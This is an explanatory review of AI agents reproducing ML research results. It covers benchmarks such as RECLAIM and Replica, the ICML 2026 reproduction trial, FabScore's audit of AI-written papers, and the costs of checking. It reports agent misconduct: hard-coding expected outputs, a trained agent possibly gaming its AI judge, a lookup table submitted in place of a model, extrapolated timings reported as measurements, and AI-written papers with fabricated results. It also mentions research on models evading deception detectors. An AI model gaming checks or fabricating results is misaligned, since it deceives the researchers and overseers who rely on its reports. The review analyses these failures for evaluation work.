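The agent ran the authors' main program in 58 of the 73 successful attempts (79%) and in 160 of the 299 failed attempts that had a label (54%). This comparison is misleading as evidence for using the authors' program, because a third of the papers had no code to run.

A fairer comparison leaves those papers out. Agents succeeded 60 times with papers that had code. If all 58 cases were among these successes, nearly every one came from running the authors' program. Agents also failed 208 times with these papers, and some of those failures are unlabelled. Even if none of the unlabelled agents ran the program, 77% of the failures involved running it. So when the authors' program existed, running it was nearly necessary for success but far from sufficient.

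Successful agents also reported any changes they made to the authors' code and showed that the changes didn't affect the calculation of the result. When they had to write a component themselves, they checked it against a number in the paper before using GPU time. Small trial runs mattered less, probably because they reveal crashes but not wrong settings. They appeared in 62% of the successes and 49% of the failures.

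### How far to trust these rates

To limit cost, Salunkhe and colleagues didn't use a Claude, GPT or Gemini model in any of the four agents, so the benchmark doesn't show what the strongest models could do when it appeared in September 2026. MiniMax also ran in a compressed form that can lose some accuracy. The simple scaffold may have held some models back too. Salunkhe and colleagues chose it so that no model would benefit from software designed for it, but GPT-5.4's results in CORE-Bench show how much a poorly matched scaffold can lower a model's score.

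There was no human baseline either, so some of the 100 papers may be impossible for anyone to reproduce. Errors in the papers may also explain some of the 76 attempts that followed the right procedure but produced results outside the tolerance.

Memorisation could have inflated the agents' results. All four models came out after the papers, so their training data may have included the released code and other people's fixes for it. Memorisation is less likely for papers whose authors released no code, which might explain some of the difference between the groups.

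Each agent tried each paper only once. DeepSeek succeeded in 14 of 34 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 58%. It succeeded on four Reimplement papers and Muse Spark on five, a difference too small to show that either agent is better at them.

### Training an agent to reproduce papers

The agents so far were general-purpose models. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained one for this work in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. They built Replica, a collection of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers in machine learning and its scientific applications. For each task they removed one results figure from a paper, and the agent had to run the experiment and redraw the figure. It had 60 minutes and one seventh of a GPU. Many experiments need more than that, and for those the agent had to design a faithful smaller version.

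The agent, Faraday, is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, the model that reproduced 13 papers in RECLAIM. Faraday decides what to do and gives the coding to a much larger model, GPT-5.5 in Codex. During training, Faraday tried each of 242 tasks several times and became more likely to make the choices found in its higher-scoring attempts. The other 68 tasks, all from scientific applications, were for testing.

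Language models scored the attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the rubric would focus on the paper's claim rather than on details such as the range of an axis. Codex then judged each attempt, and could see the original figure, read the code and rerun it. It gave marks for how closely the figures matched, how well the result supported the claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper described, how well the agent used its time and whether the agent acted honestly. The overall score was the average of these five marks.

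By this measure Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and on 60% of the scientific tasks it hadn't trained on. On the test tasks its average score was 6% better than Claude's and 8% better than GPT-5.5's. Falck and colleagues also report that Faraday was less likely to write the expected output directly into its code and more likely to shrink an experiment without changing what it tested, habits that many of RECLAIM's agents lacked.

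The gains are modest, and there is some reason to be cautious about the grading. Faraday was trained on scores from this kind of judge, so it may have learned how to raise those scores as well as how to do better work. GPT-5.5 was also Faraday's coding tool, the judge and one of the rivals. Falck and colleagues did ask 20 researchers to rank attempts without relying on the rubric, and collected 117 rankings. The researchers preferred Faraday's attempts in cases where the judge had also scored Faraday higher. This supports the judge's scores in those cases, but doesn't show whether people would agree when the judge scored a rival higher.

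An agent can also score well in Replica without recovering a pinned result. If it shrinks the experiment, its numbers will often differ from the paper's, and the judge has to decide whether the pattern is the same, which is closer to a small replication than a reproduction. Faraday could still be better at RECLAIM's tasks than the model it came from, but that would need a separate test.

Better instructions may also help. One workflow requires a coding agent to turn each numerical claim in a paper into a separate target and link every result to the run that produced it. The agent can't finish until its files pass a set of automatic checks. In twelve runs on four scientific papers, agents completed the whole procedure and matched all 158 targets. But the agents helped to choose those targets, which makes the perfect score weaker evidence of success. When agents repeated a paper, they divided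 it into different targets, varied in how closely they matched the published numbers, and used different rules for accepting evidence.

### Why 100% and 41% can both be right

It may seem odd that agents can solve all of CORE-Bench v1.1 while the best agent in RECLAIM fails with most papers whose authors released everything. The two tests differ in almost every respect that matters:

| | CORE-Bench v1.1 | RECLAIM's Run papers |
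|---|---|---|
| What the builders confirmed | The code ran and gave the results | The code, data and weights were accessible |
| What the agent had to match | The builders' own output from the code | The number in the paper |
| Size of the experiment | Under 45 minutes | Up to 96 GPU-hours allowed |
| Leading models | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Muse Spark 1.2 |
| What the grader examined | The answer | The answer and how the agent got it |
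| Best result | 39 of 39 | 14 of 34 |

The choice of papers probably explains much of the difference. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises CORE-Bench for taking its papers from Code Ocean, which favours projects that already reproduce. Authors who package their work for that site have done much of the preparation an agent would otherwise have to do. In RECLAIM, the files exist, but nobody had confirmed they would run on a new machine or produce the published number.

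The difference in models probably also explains part of the gap. Without results for the same agent on both sets of papers, we can't tell how much each difference contributes. A Claude or GPT model might do far better than 41% in RECLAIM, and DeepSeek might fall well short of 100% in CORE-Bench.

How much a failed check counts against a paper depends on how often the agent reproduces sound papers. Suppose that 80% of the papers being checked are sound, meaning that a competent attempt would reproduce them, and that an unsound paper never passes. If the agent reproduces 95% of sound papers, a failure lowers the chance that a paper is sound from 80% to about 17%. If it reproduces only 41% of them, a failure lowers the chance to about 70%. RECLAIM's 41% isn't exactly the success rate on sound papers, as some of its papers may be unsound, but an agent with a rate near 41% will fail to reproduce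 many sound papers. Before counting such a failure against the paper, a reader should check the log to see whether the agent ran the right experiment.

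## Checking a whole conference: the ICML 2026 reproductions

RECLAIM tested agents on one pinned result from each of 100 papers. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, two companies ran a much larger and looser trial. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv, which runs a site for discussing papers, asked the public to set coding agents to work on the papers accepted to ICML and to publish what the agents found.

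### The task and the logbooks

Each participant picked a paper and an agent. The agent followed instructions from Hugging Face and had to attempt the paper even if the authors had released no code or data. It first tested its code in a small run on the participant's machine. Then, where feasible, it had to run at least one substantial experiment for each experimental claim on Hugging Face's rented processors. It recorded the hardware, the settings and how the run's size compared with the paper's. Hugging Face offered $20 of computing credit to the first 750 participants who asked, but according to its *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), the credits had run out by 17 July.

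The agent kept a public logbook with a page for each claim. Software saved the commands with their output and running time. A summary page compared the reproduction's scope, hardware, time and cost with those of a full-scale one, and a bundle of scripts and results let others rerun the experiment. These requirements would be useful to anyone commissioning a check.

When a full experiment wasn't possible, the agent could run a "toy" version, for example with less data or a much weaker model. It had to label the result as a toy and explain why it couldn't run the full experiment. Replacing a commercial model with a comparable open one didn't make a result a toy, unless the model was the paper's own contribution. Such substitutions saved participants money. But checking a claim with a substitute model is a small replication, and the paper's own number could still be wrong even if the claim passes.

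An LLM judge read each logbook and gave a verdict on every claim. The scoring rules from Hugging Face (2026) awarded two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a toy result and nothing otherwise. Giving both full verdicts the same score was sensible, because participants had no reason to prefer agreeing with a paper. But the rules discouraged participants from admitting uncertainty, because someone who couldn't settle a claim earned nothing for saying so and could earn a point for work that passed as a toy result.

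The organisers offered $4,000 of computing credit in prizes, including $500 for the best falsification or negative result, and reviewed the leading logbooks themselves before naming winners. They required a trace, a record of the agent's whole session, for the $500 prize and one other. Traces were otherwise optional, so the judge had to grade many claims from whatever the participant chose to publish, whereas RECLAIM's auditor could search the agent's own files.

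### What the totals can and can't tell us

Abubakar Abid wrote up the results for Hugging Face. As Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge's verdicts came out as follows, and a paper can appear in more than one row:

| Outcome | Papers | Share of papers examined |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | About 1,135 | 51% |
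| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | About 510 | 23% |
| Independent teams got conflicting results | 242 | 11% |

Abid also gives a total of 35,908 claims. That is 16 per paper but only about five per logbook, so the total probably counts a claim once for each participant who examined it.

Participants chose their own papers, so we can't conclude that 51% of ICML's papers are reproducible or that 23% are wrong. Some participants probably looked for papers with working code and small experiments, and others for papers they suspected, since a falsification scored well and could win a prize. Many of the claims that the judge left undecided involved missing artifacts or tests that were too small, which is little evidence of whether the claims are true.

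The number of attempts also varied from paper to paper. Suppose each logbook has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one claim in a sound paper. If three participants try the paper, which is about the average, the chance that at least one of them wrongly rejects a claim is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With ten participants, it is 40%. More attempts also raise the chance that somebody verifies at least one claim, so a popular paper is more likely to count towards both the 51% and the 23%.

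Two participants accounted for about a tenth of the logbooks. The leader had 363 and ProCreations, in second place on points, had 352, or roughly 19 a day each. At that rate, neither can have read the papers or the agents' work very closely. These figures come from an unofficial recount of the public files, which another user posted in reply to ProCreations after the trial. Its totals are close to Abid's.

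The judge verified 1,770 of the leader's 1,941 claims, or 91%, while the best agent in RECLAIM reproduced 27 of 100 papers. Better models may explain part of the difference, but the trial also accepted claims that are much easier to test than a pinned result. In *Falsification logbook*, one of the runner-up's entries, the agent rejected all six claims about a relational reasoning benchmark without running a model, using only a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's own tables. For example, it recalculated a reported 45% drop in performance as 35%.

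These were the participant's own verdicts, but if the judge agreed, those few seconds earned 12 points. The arithmetic was worth doing because it takes little time and can expose a real mistake. However, it only tests whether a paper's numbers are consistent with each other, and a paper with consistent tables may still contain numbers that nobody can reproduce. Participants also worked from short claims extracted from the papers, so an extraction error could look like an error in the paper.

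To estimate a rate for a whole conference, researchers need to choose papers at random and put similar effort into each. Iversen and colleagues did choose at random for their code audit of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. Their agent found code that produced every result it traced for only 8% of the papers. That figure describes what authors release, not whether their results are right, but it makes the small number of fully reproduced ICML papers less surprising.

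### One claim, two verdicts

The recount found 405 claims across 240 papers that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. The same language model, GLM-5.2, graded every logbook, so a change of judge can't explain the conflicting verdicts.

One of these claims was a corollary, a result that follows from a theorem, covering values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 at 60 settings of a second parameter and found that the corollary failed. Another participant tested four values of α from 0.1 to 0.5 at three settings and found that it held. That participant also saw a miss at 0.66, close to the limit, but attributed it to the calculation converging slowly. The judge accepted both conclusions because each matched the evidence in its own logbook.

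If the calculation at 2/3 is right, the corollary is false as stated, no matter how many smaller values it holds for. A person comparing the two logbooks would see this quickly. But the judge had assessed each logbook separately, and the recount's author concluded that the verdict "describes the logbook, not the paper."

The judge had marked 142 of the runner-up's 267 falsified claims as verified for somebody else. A single verdict from the board, whether verified or falsified, is therefore weak evidence until someone has looked at what the agent tested. The 142 falsifications may still be right, and in the case of the corollary, the falsification looks like better work than the verification.

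Claims with two parts are also hard to judge, because the evidence may support only one of them. In *Reproduction logbook*, another of the runner-up's entries, the agent examined a paper on training language models to reason. One of the paper's claims was that rewarding a model for its intermediate steps as well as its final answer reduces its use of shortcuts and improves its reasoning. The paper's released table for hard, unfamiliar problems supports the first part. Shortcut use fell from 46% to 38% under one version of the reward and to 25% under another. But the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts also fell, from 42.8% to 3.1% and 0.7% respectively.

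The participant called the whole claim falsified. That table makes the verdict hard to dispute, but whether the paper is wrong depends on whether its authors meant the claim to apply to those hard problems, and someone has to read the paper to find that out.

### Errors that authors confirmed

Organisers or participants contacted some of the papers' authors about problems the agents found. Abid reports that authors confirmed several findings and began making corrections. The confirmed problems included a flawed theorem, code that didn't match the theory, a distorted evaluation and failures that appear only in long runs.

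The theorem concerned robustness, which is how well a method holds up when its inputs or conditions change. Such a theorem usually covers every case within stated limits, so a single counterexample refutes it. Agents are well suited to this search because they can try thousands of cases cheaply, though the theorem may still be false if they find no counterexample.

In another paper, the loss in the theory differed from the loss in the code. The loss is the quantity that training is meant to minimise. Researchers often prove that minimising a particular loss has a desirable effect, then report an experiment that seems to confirm it. If the code minimises a different loss, the experiment doesn't test the theory, even if a rerun gives exactly the published score.

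The distorted evaluation involved padding tokens. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually processes several texts at once. The program fills out the shorter texts with meaningless padding to make them all the same length, and the scoring should ignore this padding. Suppose a text has 10 real tokens and 90 padding tokens, and a model correctly predicts five of the real ones and all the padding. Its accuracy is 50% if the scoring ignores the padding and 95% if it doesn't. The size and direction of the distortion depend on the measure.

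Abid also describes counterexamples that short experiments had missed because they appeared only after many steps. An error that grows by 0.1% at each step is about 5% larger after 50 steps, which could easily pass for noise, but nearly 150 times its original size after 5,000. Agents with a small computing budget are at particular risk of confirming a false claim this way, since shortening a run is one of the easiest ways to save money.

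Some claimed falsifications turned out to be wrong when people reviewed them. A run can fail because the agent made a mistake, and the logbook may not show it. Hugging Face froze the verdicts at the deadline and kept the board online as a public record, so a falsification that somebody later disproves may still appear there. The paper's authors could fairly complain about this. A future trial could mark falsifications as provisional until the authors have had a chance to reply.

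Abid concludes that agents can help with the growing number of papers, but that people still have to look for flawed assumptions, interpret behaviour over long runs and assess non-numerical results.

### A check that tested nothing

Readers can also see in the public logbooks how bad a check can be. One participant's logbook, titled *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, covers a paper about training language models against deception detectors, which are tools meant to recognise when a model is being deceptive. Testing the paper's claims properly would require training a model with such a detector and checking whether the model became honest or learned to evade the detector.

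The agent gave five problems from a standard mathematics test to Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model with no connection to the experiment. The agent trained nothing and used no detector. The model got two problems right. Its correct answers averaged 349 words and its wrong ones 160.

The logbook listed five claims from the paper. The participant reasonably marked three as inconclusive, because testing them requires access to a model's training. The other two also concern the effects of training, but the participant marked them as toy results. One is that certain settings lead models to evade the detector, and the participant called the five answers "directionally consistent" with it. The other is that different settings can produce an honest and capable model, and the participant called the difference in length "negatively consistent" with it. It's unclear what "negatively consistent" means.

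No score on those five problems could have been evidence for or against either claim, because the test was a different experiment from the one in the paper. A toy version should be a smaller version of the original experiment, so that a surprising result gives at least some reason to doubt the paper.

The participant, not the judge, assigned these labels. The participant expected two points for them and had some reason to, because the rules listed "proxy tasks" among the things that could count as a toy. In the logbook, the participant describes the mathematics problems as a proxy. In another logbook with the same title, the participant applied the same test to a benchmark for recommending AI agents to users and expected five points. The same model got four of the five problems right this time, which also shows that a score on five problems means little.

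A simple rule would have stopped this. Before running anything, the agent should have to name a result that would count against the claim. If it can't, the claim should stay inconclusive, and it would help if an "inconclusive" verdict with a clear reason earned some credit.

### Papers that agents wrote

Checks like these find more problems when an AI system did the original research. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, examined 144 papers by AI systems, all with code. Ninety came from three automated research systems, AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS. The other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference whose papers had an AI as the main author, with some human involvement.

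The FabScore tool uses a coding agent to list every numerical result and figure in a paper and look for conflicts with the code or the saved logs. If reading these doesn't settle a claim, the agent runs the experiment. It marks each claim as verified, unverifiable or fabricated. A fabrication can be in the data (the code doesn't use the data the paper describes), the experiment (the code runs a different experiment from the one described) or the result (the number differs from what the code produced).

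Of 6,978 claims, FabScore verified 50.0%, marked 21.2% as fabricated and left 28.8% undecided. "Fabricated" is a strong word for a category that also includes wrongly programmed formulas and ordinary bugs. By the study's breakdown, about 590 of the 1,479 claims marked as fabricated involved invented data or values. That is still a lot, at about 8% of all claims.

One Agents4Science paper reported that a system reached its goal in 85.5% of trials, give or take 4.5 points. The code set this rate to 85% and added random noise to make it look like a measurement. Rerunning the code would have given about the same number, but an agent that reads the code would almost certainly notice that the result was fabricated.

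The overall rate hides large differences between the sources:

| Source | Claims verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with any fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
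| FARS (2026) | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The accepted conference papers seem to have a far smaller share of fabricated claims than the rejected ones, but FabScore could decide fewer than a third of the accepted papers' claims. Among the claims it could decide, 37% are fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones, a narrower gap than the table suggests.

FARS is the newest system and did much better than the rest, so the 21.2% may no longer describe what current systems produce. But one FARS paper reported an improvement of about 10 percentage points when its own results file showed 2.2.

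Pairs of experts checked FabScore's accusations in 30 of the papers. When Claude Code was the checking agent, the experts confirmed 142 of 144 accusations. With Codex, they confirmed 270 of 337, so about one in five was wrong. Chen, Zhao and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because it made fewer false accusations.

They didn't measure how many fabrications FabScore misses, but Codex found 128 more confirmed fabrications than Claude Code in the same 30 papers. The two agents may have divided some results into claims differently, so the counts aren't perfectly comparable. If they are roughly comparable, Claude Code found at most 53% of the fabrications in those papers, and the true rate across all 144 papers is probably well above 21.2%.

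No one has applied FabScore to a matching set of human-written papers, so it can't show that AI systems are worse than people. Iversen and colleagues' agent found a median of seven discrepancies per NeurIPS paper with code, though many were missing files rather than false results.

AI reviewers had also assessed the Agents4Science papers, working mainly from the text. They raised concerns about only 142 (13.8%) of the 1,027 fabricated claims that FabScore found in those papers. They did worst on experiments that the code didn't carry out as described, noticing about one in ten. When they noticed a problem, it was usually because the paper contradicted itself.

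## What a check costs, and when to call an expert

A language model can review a paper for about $0.50, judging by two of the systems compared in *Beyond Imitation* (2026). The model only reads the paper, though, and reading alone missed most of the fabricated results in the Agents4Science papers. Running the experiments costs more, but a typical attempt still costs little compared with an hour of an expert's time. The total cost of a check depends more on how often the attempt settles the question and how much work it leaves for people than on the price of the attempt itself.

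### The price of an attempt

The 396 RECLAIM attempts cost $4,835, or $12.21 each. Computing time, which Salunkhe and colleagues priced at $2 an hour for an H100, made up 78% of that, and the agents' use of language models made up the rest. The split varied widely between models. All of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's attempts together cost $15 for language model use and $1,338 for computing time, while Muse Spark's language model use alone cost $725.

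Only 73 attempts succeeded, so each confirmed reproduction cost about $66. MiniMax had the cheapest attempts, at $6.17, but it succeeded so rarely that each success cost $61. DeepSeek's attempts cost more than twice as much, but its successes cost $50 each. These prices are low partly because the agents stopped early. If they had used their full allowance, the computing time alone would have cost about $51 an attempt.

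RECLAIM left out the most expensive models, but *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested some of them on 36 ICML 2026 papers with released code. Five people first ran the experiments separately, with help from coding agents. The researchers kept the 1,029 results whose published numbers fell within the range predicted from those five runs. Agents then tried to reproduce these results from the released code. Claude Opus 5 reproduced 89.2% of them for $3,480 in model fees across all 36 papers, while Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced 67.6% for $392.

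That is $97 and $11 a paper, for about 29 results each. The fees exclude computing time. Each session could use eight H100s for up to 24 hours, and using the full allowance would cost another $384 at RECLAIM's rate. The work of Gemini, the cheaper model, also needed closer inspection. In one round of tests, the auditing agent rejected 173 of Gemini's 869 matching numbers because of how Gemini had obtained them, compared with 43 of 961 for Opus 5.

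Rebuilding without the original code can be cheap too. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the training data for three biology tools, a description of each tool and 12 hours on a modest GPU. Attempts cost between $12.73 and $31.24 on average, depending on the tool. Most agents matched the simplest tool on the chosen measure, but none clearly reproduced the most complex one. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to that tool's scores, but it did so by submitting a lookup table of known protein structures instead of a model that generates new ones.

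In 2025, Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour PaperBench attempt with OpenAI's o1 cost $400 in model fees, plus $66 for grading. Using o1 as the grader would have cost $830 a paper and raised the grader's F1 score only from 0.83 to 0.84. PaperBench agents had to reproduce a whole paper without the authors' code, so the lower costs since then partly reflect smaller tasks. By contrast, *PaperRepro* (2026) stopped its agents if they spent more than $4 in model fees on a social science paper.

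| Check | Price | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Review from the text (*Beyond Imitation*) | About $0.50 | Model fees |
| Social science rerun (*PaperRepro*) | About $4 at most | Model fees |
| One pinned result (Salunkhe and colleagues) | $12.21 | Model fees and computing |
| About 29 results from released code (Wang and colleagues) | $11 to $97 | Model fees |
| One biology tool without its code (Muthupandiyan and colleagues) | $13 to $31 | Model fees and computing |
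| A whole paper without its code, 2025 (Starace and colleagues) | About $466 | Model fees, including grading |

### What these prices leave out

RECLAIM's $12.21 per attempt doesn't include the automated auditor or the work of preparing the tasks. Salunkhe and colleagues had a model classify 1,000 papers, then checked 200 of them by hand to see what had been released. They could take the computing requirement directly from the paper for only 20 of the final 100. Three people also graded the attempts. A commissioner with one paper to check needs much less preparation, but someone still has to choose the pinned result, set the tolerance and read the log. At $150 an hour, the rate for human researchers in Chen and colleagues' study of deception and other misbehaviour, one hour of this work costs as much as 12 attempts.

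The audit is worth paying for. Two people reviewed 818 outcomes from *ReproBridge* and found 39 in which the agent had not properly measured the result. Codex had missed eight of these and Claude had missed 15. In one case, an agent timed part of a training run at 32.5 seconds, scaled the figure up to the full dataset and reported the resulting 206 seconds as a measurement.

Paying more at the start can also make later checks easier. Wang and colleagues had Opus 5 turn each paper's release into a package with repaired code, installation instructions, scripts for each experiment and a guide. With these packages, all four models they tested recovered more than 90% of the results, and model fees fell by 17% to 24%. But each package cost about $140 in model fees. By their figures, the savings would cover that after 8 to 13 repeat checks with the Claude models, and after 77 with Gemini. A package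 makes sense for a paper that many people will build on, or for authors who want to find faults before they submit. It is a poor investment for a single check, unless the higher success rate is worth the money.

### What a pass or a failure says about the number

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim is true after a check, based on three inputs: how likely the claim seemed beforehand, how often the agent recovers true claims, and how often it appears to recover false ones. "True" here means only that a competent person who followed the paper would get the reported number, within the tolerance. The paper's conclusion might still not follow from that number.

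Take a claim that a reader thinks is 80% likely to be true, from a paper without code. Assume that the agent recovers 15% of true claims, about the best rate in RECLAIM for such papers. Assume also that it passes 2% of untrue ones, perhaps by copying the number without the auditor noticing. Out of 1,000 such claims, 800 are true and the agent recovers 120 of them. It also passes four of the 200 untrue claims. Then

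true after a pass = 120 / (120 + 4) ≈ 97%

true after a failure = 680 / (680 + 196) ≈ 78%.

The failure hardly changes the reader's belief, because the agent fails with most true claims anyway.

The 15% pass rate for true claims is probably a little low, because it covers all of RECLAIM's papers without code, sound or not. If the rate were 18%, a failure would still leave the probability at 77%. The 2% pass rate for untrue claims is a guess, and it matters more. If the agent passed 10% of untrue claims, a pass would raise the probability only to 86%. A commissioner who relies on passes from a weak agent should therefore pay for the audit before paying for more attempts.

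A failed reproduction is stronger evidence against a claim when the agent is strong and the code works. People had already obtained every number that the *ReproBridge* agents attempted, so Opus 5's 89% success rate is a fairly direct estimate of how often it recovers true claims under those conditions. With the other assumptions unchanged, a failure would lower the probability that a claim is true from 80% to 31%. The drop should be smaller for an ordinary paper, whose code may not work. Wang and colleagues excluded 186 results because of missing files, software problems or broken code, and an agent could fail on such a release even if the published number were right.

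### A budget for 100 papers

Suppose an organisation wants to check 100 papers, and an expert's time costs $600 per paper to reproduce the main number and $200 to judge whether it supports the conclusion. This $800 estimate is optimistic, because it buys just over five hours at $150 an hour, and Starace and colleagues expected an expert to need at least several days to rebuild a whole paper.

Without agents, the checks cost $80,000. With agents, the organisation pays $12 for an attempt at each of the 100 papers, or $1,200. If the agents settle 26 papers, about as many as the best agent did in RECLAIM, experts check the other 74 for $59,200, which brings the total to $60,400. But an agent's pass shows only that the number can be reproduced. If an expert still spends $200 judging the validity of each of the 26, the total rises to $65,600, 18% less than the cost without agents.

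In general,

saving = papers settled × (full check − validity reading) − all papers × price of an attempt,

which here is 26 × ($800 − $200) − 100 × $12 = $14,400. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $65,600 | 18.0% |
| An attempt costs $24 | $66,800 | 16.5% |
| The validity reading costs $400 | $70,800 | 11.5% |
| Agents settle 13 papers | $73,400 | 8.3% |
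| Agents settle 52 papers | $50,000 | 37.5% |
| Each attempt also needs half an hour of a person's time | $73,100 | 8.6% |
| Each attempt also needs an hour of a person's time | $80,600 | A loss of 0.8% |

Doubling the number of papers settled changes the total most, by $15,600, but adding an hour of a person's time to each attempt changes it by almost as much. Doubling the price of an attempt has the smallest effect. A commissioner is most likely to forget the last two rows. Choosing the pinned result and reading the log take time for every paper, including those the agent fails to settle. At $144 a paper, or slightly less than an hour, this work cancels the whole saving.

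Failed attempts may recover some of that money, because an expert who takes over from an agent may find the software installed and several approaches already ruled out. If this saved a tenth of the expert's time on the 74 unsettled papers, it would be worth $5,920.

A more expensive agent could also save more. People had obtained 70% of the results selected for *ReproBridge*, and Opus 5 recovered 89% of those, or about 63% of all the results selected. If an agent settled 63 of 100 papers, the organisation could pay up to $378 a paper for the attempt and the preparation without losing money. Opus 5's fees were far below that, but a long run on eight GPUs could use up the rest of the $378.

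### When to rerun, ask or hand over

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, studied how to combine a cheap, unreliable check with a costly, reliable one. They show that the best policy sets two thresholds on the cheap check's score. It accepts answers above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the costly check. They tested the policy on mathematical reasoning and sequential decisions, but it also suits reproduction. A pass with a clean log can be enough to accept a number, but most failures should go to the costly check, because a failure is rarely enough to reject a number, especially when the agent had no code.

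An attempt is worth making when

chance of settling the paper > (price of the attempt + preparation) / expert time saved.

If an attempt costs $12, takes half an hour to prepare and saves $600 when it succeeds, the agent needs at least a 14.5% chance of success to break even. The best success rates in RECLAIM for papers with code were 41% with the weights and 27% without, so both kinds are worth a rerun. At a 15% success rate, an attempt at a paper without code only about breaks even. These rates are averages over easy and hard papers, and a paper that needs a week of training may not be worth attempting even if its code is excellent.

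If the first attempt fails, the log should determine the next step:

| Situation | Next step |
|---|---|
| Code and data are available, and the experiment is affordable | Rerun it with an agent |
| The agent couldn't install the software, stopped early or ran the wrong experiment | Try a second agent and tell it what went wrong |
| A setting or file is missing, or the paper and code disagree | Ask the authors |
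| The authors don't reply, or a sound attempt still misses the number | Call an expert |
| The decision depends mainly on the comparison, the measure or the breadth of the conclusion | Call an expert at once |

Installation failures are good problems to hand to a second agent. In *ReproBridge*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 couldn't install compatible image-processing libraries for six experiments in a paper called WBMM. After another agent worked out the installation, a new session ran all six without changing the paper's code and obtained the published numbers.

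A second agent is much less useful if the first failed because of missing information. One paper in *ReproBridge* gives a learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's parameters) of 0.0001, but its code uses 0.001. An agent can try both, but only the authors can say which one produced the published number. An email takes a few minutes, and Raff reproduced most of the papers whose authors answered him, so the commissioner should write to the authors before paying for another attempt.

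A second attempt after a failure also needs a stated reason. If two agents each pass 2% of untrue claims and their errors are independent, at least one of them will pass nearly 4% of those claims. If the agents tend to make the same mistakes, a second failure adds little evidence against the paper.

The $200 reading in the last row of the table can save the cost of a rerun. If an expert already suspects that a test doesn't measure what the paper says it measures, rerunning the test won't resolve the doubt, whether it passes or fails. In that case, the reading should come first, and the rerun should follow only if the paper holds up.

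### The cost of false alarms

The budget above leaves out what failures cost other people. If 80 of the 100 papers report true numbers and all 26 passes are correct, then 54 of the 74 papers that failed also report true numbers. Suppose the organisation published every failure as a reason to doubt the paper, and researchers spent four hours defending each of those 54. At $150 an hour, that would cost them $32,400, more than twice what the organisation saved. Editors and reviewers would then have to read both sides.

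*ReproBridge* indicates how often the attempt is at fault when a reproduction fails. In the first round of tests, the four models failed 973 times to recover results that people had already obtained. With the repaired packages, 813 of those failures became successes. In one case, the released code had silently put all 10,000 test images into a single category. Gemini got a loss of 8.898 with that code and 2.288 after the repair, while the paper reported 2.303. Anyone who took the first number as evidence of a false result would have wrongly accused the authors, whose mistake was releasing faulty code.

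Lists of discrepancies can also waste authors' time. Wang and colleagues had agents compare the 36 papers with their code, and the agents reported 238 contradictions, or six to seven per paper. Nobody checked the list by hand, and people had reproduced most of the selected results anyway. A commissioner should ask authors only about discrepancies that could change the pinned result.

The auditors raised few false alarms. In the 818 outcomes that people reviewed, Codex and Claude each wrongly rejected four of the 779 valid ones. The greater danger is that someone mistakes an agent's failure for the paper's failure. People who reviewed the claimed falsifications in the ICML trial rejected some of them. A report of a failed attempt should therefore identify the agent and the number it failed to obtain, and include the log. The authors should see the report before it becomes public, and a reviewer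 should give it little weight until someone knows why the attempt failed.

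## Safety results that reproduce but do not show what they claim

A paper's conclusion can be wrong even when every number reproduces. This risk is especially high in safety research because many of its claims rely on proxies for things such as honesty or what a model believes.

Sometimes the experiment lacks a control that would rule out another explanation for the result. Sometimes a method can score well without having the property the score is meant to measure. And sometimes the result holds for the cases tested, but the authors or their readers apply it to others. One paper can have all three faults.

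### A method for finding what a model believes

A language model can output a statement that conflicts with information it learned in training, for example because it has also learned to repeat a common misconception. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to recover that information without relying on the model's answers or on human labels. CCS uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text.

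CCS takes yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and records the model's activations for two versions of each, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The most obvious difference between the versions is the last word, so CCS subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "No" versions. It then trains a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, which the researcher reads as the probability that the text is true.

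Training a probe normally requires the right answers. CCS relies instead on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be right. If p(x+) is the probe's output for the "Yes" version and p(x−) its output for the "No" version, training minimises the average of

loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises this and is zero only if one of the two probabilities is zero.

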